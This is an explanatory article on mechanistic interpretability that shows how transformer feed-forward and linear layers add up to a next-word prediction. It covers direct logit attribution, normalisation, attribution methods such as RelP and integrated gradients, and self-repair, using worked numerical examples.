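# Explaining a language model's next-word predictions from its feed-forward and other linear layers

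## What are the linear layers of a language model, and how do they lead to the next word?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. To write a paragraph, it repeatedly makes a prediction, appends a word, and starts again on the longer text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, which a training procedure sets, not a person. To explain why a model completed a sentence as it did, a researcher has to work backwards from those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by breaking the computation into parts a human can follow.

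Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and multiplying that total by one last matrix gives the scores for the next word. A prediction is therefore very nearly a sum, so we can ask which terms contributed most to it. How well we can answer this depends on which parts of the network are linear in the mathematical sense.

### One prompt, step by step

Early researchers often studied GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", its tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and each of the prompt's five words is one token. The model then looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It adds to each row a second vector that encodes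 the token's position in the text. Most newer models instead encode position later, inside the attention step, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

There are now five vectors of width 768, one per token. They are the starting state of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A transformer layer has two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each makes one addition:

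$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

GPT-2 small has twelve such layers, so the vector at each position receives twenty-four additions on top of its embedding. Layers never overwrite this vector, so a layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative.

Attention moves information from one position to another, and it is the only part of the model that does. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. For the position of "is", a head computes a score for each of the five positions (itself included, later ones never) and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

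$$\text{head}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Suppose an attention head at "is" puts a weight of 0.8 on "France". The head multiplies the "France" vector by $W_V W_O$, scales the result by 0.8, and adds it to the residual stream at "is". Without a step like this, the last position would contain no information about France.

The feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. After the twelfth one, only the vector at "is" matters for the next word, since the vectors at the other four positions predict tokens that the prompt already contains. The model normalises this last vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. GPT-2 saves parameters by using its embedding matrix a second time here. The result is 50,257 scores, one per token,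 and each score is a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\,\text{logit}(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\,\text{logit}(w')}}$$

The next-word probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "London", then "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other 50,255 logits are.

### Inside the feed-forward layer

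The feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and without the constant terms that some models add at each stage:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

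In GPT-2 small, the first matrix maps 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second maps those back to 768. The function $g$ is the activation function. The 2017 transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle belongs to one neuron. A neuron has an input weight vector $k_u$, which is a column of $W_{\text{in}}$, and an output weight vector $v_u$, which is a row of $W_{\text{out}}$. (Some papers say columns for the latter; the object is the same.) The output weight vector also has the name value vector, and it should not be confused with attention's value matrix, which is a different thing with an unluckily similar name. Written neuron by neuron, the formula becomes a weighted sum:

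$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} n_u v_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot k_u)$$

The activation $n_u$ changes with every input, but the value vector $v_u$ is fixed after training. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the product $n_u v_u$ a sub-update. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its twelve layers, so it produces 36,864 sub-updates for each token, but only a few are large.

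That is a lot of machinery. The two feed-forward matrices of one GPT-2 small layer hold about 4.7 million numbers, against 2.4 million for the attention matrices beside them, which agrees with the two-thirds share of parameters that Elhage and colleagues give for a standard transformer. (The share leaves the embedding matrix out. In a model this small the embedding adds another 38.6 million numbers, and the feed-forward share of the whole drops to a little under half.)

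Current models mostly use a different feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions with a third matrix, and the one that caught on is SwiGLU:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{in}}\big)\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Swish is another smoothed ReLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer offset the extra matrix by using fewer neurons, 2,048 instead of 3,072. On a test of filling in missing stretches of text, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for plain ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers more efficient to run, still lists SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated form, used in models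 including Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

What becomes of the neuron? Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models with gated layers and describe each neuron by three vectors instead of two: a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector. The activation is now a product,

$$n_u = \text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

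and the output is still the sum of activations times value vectors, so everything that relies on that sum carries over. One thing does not. A ReLU activation is never negative, and a GELU activation never falls below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron that is strongly active always adds its value vector. A gated neuron can be strongly active in either direction, adding its value vector on one input and subtracting it on the next. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour exactly as it was. It follows that the sign of a gated neuron's value vector means nothing by itself, and that nobody can tell from that vector alone which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers. Early findings about what GPT-2's neurons "promote" need some care before anyone applies them to a Llama.

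### Which steps are linear

A function is linear if its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a fixed matrix meets both conditions. The last matrix of a transformer multiplies a sum of many terms, and multiplying each term separately and adding the results would give the same output. The output can therefore be split into a contribution from each term.

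| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Yes |
| Attention: value and output matrices | Yes |
| Attention: the weights $a_{ij}$ | No; they depend on products of stream vectors and a softmax |
| Feed-forward: each matrix | Yes |
| Feed-forward: activation function, and the product in gated layers | No |
| Normalisation | No, because of one division |
| Unembedding | Yes |
| Final softmax | No |

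Two of the entries marked "No", attention and normalisation, can still be analysed largely with matrices if some values are held fixed. An attention head is linear in the vectors it combines once its attention weights are known, so an analyst can record those weights from a run, hold them fixed, and treat the rest of the head as one matrix. GPT-2's version of normalisation, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by learned constants and adds others. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division can be merged into neighbouring matrices, and that the division only multiplies the whole vector by a single number. Ferrando and colleagues note that treating this number as a constant turns layer normalisation into a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector. The same treatment applies to RMSNorm, a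 simpler variant used in Llama 2 and other later models, which drops the subtraction and keeps the division.

The activation function is harder to work around, and it makes "linear layer" a loose name for a feed-forward block. In programming libraries, a linear layer is a single matrix multiplication. A feed-forward block contains two of these, or three with a gate, and people tend to use the name for the whole block. But the block is not linear, because its activation function doesn't preserve sums. ReLU turns 3 into 3 and −3 into 0, which sum to 3, yet it turns 3 + (−3) into 0. A gated block would be nonlinear even without an activation function, because doubling the input doubles both factors of the product and so quadruples the output.

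Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices of GPT-2's feed-forward layer would multiply together into a single 768-by-768 matrix, and the 3,072 neurons would lose any separate identity. Ferrando and colleagues show that in a purely linear network, one can rotate the hidden numbers by any amount, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same output, so there is no reason to expect any particular hidden number to mean anything. The activation function acts on each hidden number separately, so rotating them would generally change the output. This gives researchers some reason to hope that individual neurons are worth studying.

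The name "linear layer" is only partly accurate for a feed-forward block, which is linear in its activations but nonlinear in its input. Once the activations for "The capital of France is" are known, the block's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by those activations. That sum does not explain why the activations have those values.

Other questions call for an experiment on the running model, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two basic kinds. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, then runs the rest of the model. The resulting change in the logit of "Paris", for example, measures how much the prediction depended on that component. Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, for instance from "The capital of Italy is" into the run about France. If "Rome" then scores higher than "Paris", the copied value carried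 information that distinguishes the two countries.

### How the question arose

In 2020 a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong proposed the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, count it as the first technique for translating a transformer's inner vectors into words. The logit lens decodes the total at each layer, but not the separate terms that were added to produce it.

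In December of the same year *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offered a way of thinking about some of those terms. The paper set the feed-forward formula beside that of a neural memory, an older design that stores pairs of keys and values, compares the input with every key and returns a blend of the values:

$$\text{Memory}(x) = \text{softmax}(x K^\top)\, V, \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

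The formulas differ in one function. Softmax divides a total weight of one among the keys, whereas an activation function such as ReLU acts on each key independently, so many keys can be active at once, or none. In this interpretation, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value returned when the key matches (hence "value vector"). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still bases its study of what individual value vectors represent on this comparison.

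A year after the memory paper, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argued that the residual stream is only a sum of what heads and neurons have added, so it is not the fundamental object to study. They preferred to multiply out the weights to see how each contributor connects to the logits. They did this for toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, while GPT-3 at the time had 96 layers and used both attention and feed-forward layers. They deliberately left out feed-forward layers, on which they had made much less progress than on attention. They found it hard to form any hypothesis about what most neurons do, and they called this limited progress a major weakness of their work.

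Geva and colleagues took up that missing part in March 2022. Mor Geva had also led the memory paper, and the new paper combined its neuron-by-neuron analysis of the feed-forward layer with the view of the stream as a sum. It explicitly aimed to reverse-engineer how these layers build a prediction. The team studied GPT-2 and a sixteen-layer network trained on Wikipedia text, which have about 36,000 and 65,000 value vectors respectively. They multiplied individual value vectors by the output embedding to list the tokens whose scores each vector raises most. Many of the lists had a recognisable theme, such as food and drink or units of measurement.

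## How can a single prediction be divided among the layers that produced it?

The token lists that Geva and colleagues compiled describe what a value vector promotes on any prompt that activates it. Direct logit attribution uses the same multiplication to explain a single prediction. It multiplies each component's output on that prompt by the unembedding, which gives the component's additive share of a logit. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, trace the technique to the original logit lens post and to the framework of Elhage and colleagues.

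### One logit as a sum of shares

The derivation is short if we leave the final normalisation aside for a moment. At the last position of the prompt, the final residual stream is the token's embedding $x_0$ plus the output of every attention head and every feed-forward layer. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit of a token $w$ is the sum of each term's dot product with $d_w$, the unembedding's column for $w$:

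$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot d_w + \sum_{l,h} \text{head}_{l,h} \cdot d_w + \sum_{l} \text{FFN}_l \cdot d_w$$

Each term is a single number. Ferrando and colleagues use this equation in their primer to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so the sum has one term for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the feed-forward layers. That makes 157 terms, plus any constants the model adds.

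An invented model with two coordinates and a two-word vocabulary shows how the shares behave. Its unembedding maps the first coordinate to the logit of "Paris" and the second to the logit of "Rome".

| Component | Output | Share of "Paris" | Share of "Rome" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First feed-forward layer | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
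| Second feed-forward layer | (2, −0.5) | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The model predicts "Paris" with a logit difference of 2. The second feed-forward layer contributes most to this difference, and the first pushes towards "Rome".

### Why researchers compare two logits

The "Paris" column is misleading on its own. Attention's share there is twice the embedding's, but attention also raises "Rome" by 0.5, and once we subtract that, the two components' shares are equal. A component that added 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would top any ranking of single-logit shares without changing any probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Subtracting one token's logit from the other's removes whatever a component adds equally to both.

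Dividing up a logit difference explains only why the model scored "Paris" above "Rome", and the explanation changes if "Rome" is replaced with another word. A feed-forward layer that raised the logits of all capital cities equally would contribute zero to this difference, although without it the model might have continued with "a" or "located".

Shares of a logit are also not shares of a probability. What adds up in the logits multiplies in the odds:

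$$\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Rome})} = e^{0.5} \times e^{0.5} \times e^{-1.5} \times e^{2.5} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

The second feed-forward layer multiplies the odds of "Paris" by about 12, whatever the other components do. The 88% probability of "Paris" can't be divided in a comparable way, because each component's share depends on the order in which we count them. The embedding adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which raises the probability from 50% to 62% if we count it first, or from 82% to 88% if we count it last. A claim that a layer "supplied 30% of the probability" therefore depends on a rule for the order that isn't part of the model.

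### Splitting heads and feed-forward layers further

A head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its share divides by source token. With the attention weights $a_{ij}$ at their recorded values, the part that comes from position $j$ is

$$a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O) \cdot d_w$$

Suppose that the attention output in the invented model came from one head, which put a weight of 0.8 on "France" and 0.2 on "capital", and that the value and output matrices turn the vectors of those two tokens into (1, 0.25) and (1, 1.5). "France" then contributes (0.8, 0.2), which adds 0.6 to the logit difference, and "capital" contributes (0.2, 0.3), which subtracts 0.1. We would have concluded from the attention weights alone that both words helped, in a ratio of four to one, because the weights are always positive and don't show what the head copies from each position.

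A feed-forward layer's contribution can be split among its neurons in the same way. Neuron $u$'s share is its activation times the dot product of its value vector with the token's column, $n_u\,(v_u \cdot d_w)$. For example, the second feed-forward layer's output of (2, −0.5) could come from one neuron with activation 2 and value vector (1.25, 0), and another with activation 0.5 and value vector (−1, −1). The first neuron then accounts for all of the layer's 2.5 contribution to the difference between the two cities' scores, because the second lowers both scores equally.

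In the first layer, the vector at the position of "France" represents only that word, so a head's output from that position can be attributed to "France". By the tenth, nine attention layers have mixed other words into the vector, and the attribution is less reliable. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, tried two methods. Their Logit method ignores the mixing and credits each position's whole contribution to the word at that position. Their ALTI-Logit method estimates, for each layer, what proportion of every vector came from each position in the layer below, then multiplies these proportions through the layers to trace contributions back to the original words. In their illustration, the model is about to predict "time", and the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes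 up half of the second position's vector and a quarter of the third's, so the method credits it with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The team tested both methods on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters, such as those where the subject's head noun determines the choice between "has" and "have". On GPT-2 small, both methods ranked the deciding word higher than gradient-based methods and a method that deletes words one at a time did. ALTI-Logit did best when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

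This test measures agreement with grammarians, but a model can get a verb right for another reason. Ferrando and colleagues guarded against one such case by dropping two sets of sentences in which a quantifier like "many" revealed the answer. A subtler weakness is that the mixing proportions measure how much of a vector came from a word, but not which part of the vector the head used. In the illustration, "upon" gets half of the 10 even if everything the head used came from the other half. ALTI-Logit's word scores also cover only what attention added at the last position. The feed-forward shares stay in the sum as separate terms that aren't credited to any word.

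### What normalisation does to the shares

Root-mean-square normalisation divides the final vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, which for (3, 1) is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} \approx 2.24$. The logit difference shrinks from 2 to 0.89, and the four shares become 0.22, 0.22, −0.67 and 1.12. The shares still add up exactly to the logit difference, and their order and signs are unchanged.

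A component's share can be inaccurate as a prediction of what would happen without that component. With the second feed-forward layer removed, the vector is (1, 1.5), and "Rome" leads by 0.5 before normalisation. If we freeze the scale at 2.24, the predicted logit difference is −0.22. A model run without the layer would instead compute a new scale of about 1.27 from the shorter vector, giving a difference of −0.39. The real drop is therefore 1.29, not the 1.12 predicted from the share, because the layer had also been lengthening the vector, which shrank the other components' contributions. Freezing the scale still gives the correct winner in this example, since division by a positive number never changes a sign, but the margin is wrong.

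A two-coordinate model exaggerates the effect, since one layer supplies most of the vector. In a real residual stream, with hundreds of coordinates and dozens of additions, a single component usually moves the scale much less. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves normalisation out of the formula for simplicity, on the grounds that a first-order approximation captures it well. The note is more useful for another distinction. If $a$ is the output of one attention head and $R(a)$ is everything the model computes afterwards, then

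$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Direct logit attribution measures only the first term, the direct effect. The second term contains the head's indirect effect, which passes through later layers that use its output. It also contains whatever those layers would have output anyway, so isolating the indirect effect requires comparison with a second run. Removing the last feed-forward layer, as above, is the simplest case because no layers come after it. Removing the attention layer would change the input to both feed-forward layers. In real models, later layers sometimes make up for part of such a loss, an effect called self-repair. Jantsch and colleagues object that early layers are hard to interpret from direct shares alone because their influence passes mostly through later layers.

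### Freezing the whole network on one input

One approach is to treat every nonlinear step as we just treated the scale, by recording its value on one input and holding it fixed. The remaining function is linear, so we can trace credit for the prediction back through the network to the prompt.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, did this by keeping a separate vector for each word of the prompt. At the start, the vector at "is" belongs entirely to "is". Each attention layer brings in pieces from the other positions, weighted by the attention weights the model actually used, and the method files every piece under the word it came from. For normalisation, it divides each piece by the standard deviation of the undivided vector. For the activation function, it substitutes the tangent line at the neuron's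 actual input, multiplies each piece by the line's slope, and sends the intercept to a common remainder, where the model's learned constants also end up. After the last layer, the pieces and the remainder add up to the true final vector, and the unembedding turns each piece into a share of every logit:

$$z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} z'_{i,k} + b_i$$

Here $z'_{i,k}$ is the list of logit shares from word $k$, and $b_i$ is the remainder. To score a word, Oh and Schuler subtract its shares, apply softmax again, and record how far the log probability of the next word falls. This needs only one run of the model. On OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes over two collections of mostly news text. Words that often occur together with the predicted word mattered most, followed by words linked to it by grammar or by reference to the same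 thing. The scores do not show what the model would predict if the word were missing, because the model's attention weights would then change.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to much larger models, up to Qwen 3 14B. The starting point is that many nonlinear steps have the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ depends on the input. Swish, for instance, is $z$ times a sigmoid of $z$. Golden freezes the $A(x)$ part everywhere, including the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation, and computes the Jacobian of what remains. A Jacobian is the matrix of all derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and this version is the "detached" Jacobian, after the software command that does the freezing. The result is one matrix per prompt token, and the output is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding:

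$$y = \sum_{i} J_i\, x_i$$

The reconstruction matched the model's output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian, computed without freezing, gave a much larger error. Golden's computation took about ten seconds for an eight-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B. The method works only on models whose linear layers have no constant terms, which include many recent open models.

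The matrices had very low rank, so a few directions carry nearly all of their effect. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular direction. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, where 1 is the minimum. Later tokens had higher values. Llama continues the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". For this prompt, the strongest output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens.

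### RelP and integrated gradients

Computing full matrices is more than most attribution tasks need. *RelP*, short for relevance patching, uses the same freezing to give each internal component one score. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes credit backwards through a network while keeping the total constant. In the version that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a bar marks a value held fixed during the backward pass:

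| Step | In the model | Under RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \text{rms}(x)$ | $x / \overline{\text{rms}(x)}$ |
| Activation (Swish) | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | $z \cdot \overline{\sigma(z)}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ | $\sum_j \overline{a_{ij}}\, x_j W_V W_O$ |
| Gating | $g \times h$ | same product, with the gradient through each factor halved |

The rule for gating halves the gradients to prevent double counting. If the gate is 2 and the linear input is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. With the gradients halved, each factor gets 3, and the total is 6.

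A component's score is then the change in its output between a baseline $v'$ and the actual run $v$, multiplied by the gradient of the frozen model:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

Here $m$ is usually a logit difference, and the baseline is either zero or the component's value on a contrasting prompt. One backward pass scores every component.

Integrated gradients, an earlier and widely used method, leaves the model nonlinear. It moves the component gradually from the baseline to its actual value and averages the ordinary gradient along the way:

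$$\text{IG}(v) = (v - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v' + \alpha(v-v')} d\alpha$$

The invented model shows how far apart these methods can be. Take the second feed-forward layer, normalisation included, with zero as the baseline:

| Method | Credit to the second feed-forward layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient times output | 0.63 |
| Frozen scale (direct logit attribution, RelP) | 1.12 |
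| Integrated gradients | 1.29 |
| Actual change when the layer is removed | 1.29 |

The ordinary gradient does worst. Doubling the final vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the gradient shares of the four components must add up to zero. The shares are 0.09, −0.09, −0.63 and 0.63, and together they account for none of the actual 0.89. Freezing the normalisation scale fixes this. Integrated gradients exactly matches the effect of removing a component because the integral of a derivative is the total change, at least when only one component changes and the integral is exact.

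In a deep network, the integral must be approximated, which introduces sampling error. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes per score, whereas RelP takes one, and they cite earlier evidence that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models. They used both methods to select the components that decide between singular and plural verbs, then tested the selections on the original, unfrozen model. For this model and task, RelP's selections were better in almost all settings, even though RelP has a known bias and integrated gradients is more principled. Its selections of feed-forward neurons were good enough to revive interest in circuits made of single neurons. RelP did not have this advantage on sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

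*RelP* (2025) compares its method and the ordinary gradient with activation patching, the standard that both try to approximate. Activation patching is slow because it reruns the model for every component. The prompts were sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the right answer is the name not yet repeated. RelP agreed more closely with activation patching than the ordinary gradient did, particularly for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. The comparison covered eight models from four families, the largest of which was Qwen2 7B.

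The freezing methods above take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attended to "France". Jantsch and colleagues try to explain this by also sending credit back through the queries and keys that determine attention, but the shares then no longer add up exactly. They tested their method by blanking out the prompt words it ranked highest, then by keeping only those words, and combined the two results into one score (higher is better). On factual sentences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 28.1, integrated gradients 14.6 and a random ranking 8.6. Using just the last layer's attention weights scored 19.6, better than integrated gradients, so a more elaborate method is not necessarily more faithful.

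### Does an exact linear map explain the prediction?

It is tempting to conclude from an error of $10^{-13}$ that a language model is secretly a linear system and that Golden's matrices explain it. The reconstruction cannot carry that much weight. For any function at all, and any nonzero input $x$ with output $y$, the matrix

$$M = \frac{y\,x^\top}{x^\top x}$$

satisfies $Mx = y$ exactly. It has rank one, and it says nothing about how the function works. Golden's matrices have a much better claim to attention because they come from the model's own weights, step by step. Still, the tiny error shows that the bookkeeping is right, and an unhelpful matrix would pass the same test.

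Requiring the shares and any remainder to add up exactly to the output does not determine the shares either. In the gating example above, RelP assigns 3 to the gate and 3 to the linear input, while Golden's method freezes the gate and assigns all 6 to the linear input. Jantsch and colleagues make the division an adjustable setting. The activation function can also be handled in more than one way. At an input of 1, GELU returns 0.84. The tangent line used by Oh and Schuler credits the input with 1.08 and leaves a remainder of −0.24, while freezing the multiplying factor credits the input with 0.84 and leaves no remainder. All of these methods reproduce the output exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

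A stronger test would be to predict the output for a changed input, but Golden states that the matrices are valid only at the input that produced them. A short distance away, they look completely different. Golden argues that this matters less for language models than it might seem, since real prompts consist of whole tokens and nobody needs to know what happens at a point between two words. That answers an objection about tiny changes, but the question "why Paris?" usually involves changing a word, such as replacing France with Italy. The old matrices don't predict the answer "Rome", and the method has to compute new ones from a new run on the changed prompt.

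Golden offers one piece of evidence from changed inputs. It takes a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and uses it to steer the model on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", and Llama 3.1 8B, asked about Arizona, placed a Golden Gate trail in the Grand Canyon. So the matrix contains something about the bridge that still affects the output when the prompt changes. However, these are pilot results with one example per model, and a matrix dominated by a few output directions will tend to push any input towards the same words. Adding a fixed "bridge" vector might have worked as well, but the pilot did not test this.

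### Are neuron contributions strictly linear?

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, make a bolder claim about single neurons. Their paper is about editing facts that a model must combine in several steps, and its appendix contains a theorem called "Strict Linearity of Neuron Contribution". According to the theorem, each feed-forward neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons. The logit for any set $S$ of active neurons would be

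$$z_w(S) = z_{\text{base}} + \sum_{u \in S} n_u\,(v_u \cdot d_w)$$

On a single recorded run without normalisation, this is direct logit attribution, and it is correct. The theorem also allows $S$ to be any set, which implies that a researcher could switch neurons off and read the new logit from the formula. But the proof multiplies the final vector directly by the unembedding, skipping the normalisation in between. As the invented model showed, the normalisation scale depends on all components together, so removing one changes the shares of the rest.

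A more serious gap is that the proof treats each $n_u$ as a fixed number, although a neuron's activation depends on the residual stream, which earlier neurons have written to. Suppose an early neuron adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" directly and also writes the pattern that activates a later neuron, which adds another 3. Without the early neuron, the later one's activation stays at zero. The formula predicts that removing the early neuron lowers the logit by 1, but in the model the logit falls by 4.

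The paper's own experiments show this kind of dependence. Yang and colleagues report that "query" neurons in the middle layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, activate "value" neurons in later layers, which then make the answer more likely. When they switched off the top 100 query neurons in two layers, the model's performance fell by 46% for one layer and 62% for the other. The number of active value neurons in the three layers they tracked fell from 77 to 17, which could not have happened if the layers were strictly independent.

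## Does a large contribution mean that a component caused the prediction?

GPT-J's "query" neurons affect the prediction by activating later neurons, and direct logit attribution credits the later neurons for this effect. It can also give a large share of the credit to a component whose removal barely changes the prediction. Both errors arise because later layers react to what a component adds.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

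Call the logit difference on the original run $m$, and suppose we ablate one component. We can hold every later component at its original output, which gives a logit difference of $m_{\text{held}}$, or let the later layers recompute, which gives $m_{\text{rerun}}$. Then

$$\text{direct} = m - m_{\text{held}}, \qquad \text{total} = m - m_{\text{rerun}}, \qquad \text{indirect} = \text{total} - \text{direct}$$

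If the ablation sets the component's output to zero and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the component's direct effect equals its share under direct logit attribution.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference, and that when we ablate it, a later layer's share rises from 0.5 to 1.7. The direct effect is 2. The later layer gives back 1.2, so the logit difference falls by only 0.8, which is the total effect. The 1.2 is the compensation, the direct effect minus the total effect. Now compare this component with the early neuron from the previous section, which added 1 itself and activated another neuron worth 3:

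| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component with a compensating later layer | 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Early neuron that activates another | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The first component has twice the direct effect of the second but only a fifth of its total effect.

### How much do real models repair?

Researchers first noticed such compensation in GPT-2 small, on sentences that end with one of two names. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name, other heads partly compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found that ablating a whole attention layer caused another layer to compensate. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. The effects also appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout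 alone cannot explain them.

They tested Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, on 1,208 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest for layer 23, at about 0.69 logits for each logit of direct effect. A straight line with that slope accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on a broad sample of pretraining text, replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated passage. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, self-repair offset only part of the head's direct effect, and removing the head still lowered the correct token's logit on average.

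The repair was also noisy. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how far the logit would move. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. This rules out any simple correction, such as assuming that late heads always lose 70% of their effect to repair.

### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or neuron reacts. In Pythia-1B, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, and yet such heads showed self-repair too. If $S$ is the normalisation scale on the original run and $S'$ the scale after ablation, then

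$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides gives the repair:

$$\text{repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and normalisation amplifies the remaining score. In the invented two-coordinate model, the remaining score favoured "Rome", so amplification made the drop in score larger. In a trained model, the other components often favour the same token as the removed head, and amplification then offsets part of the drop. Even a ratio of 1.02 increases a 10-logit difference between two tokens by 0.2 logits.

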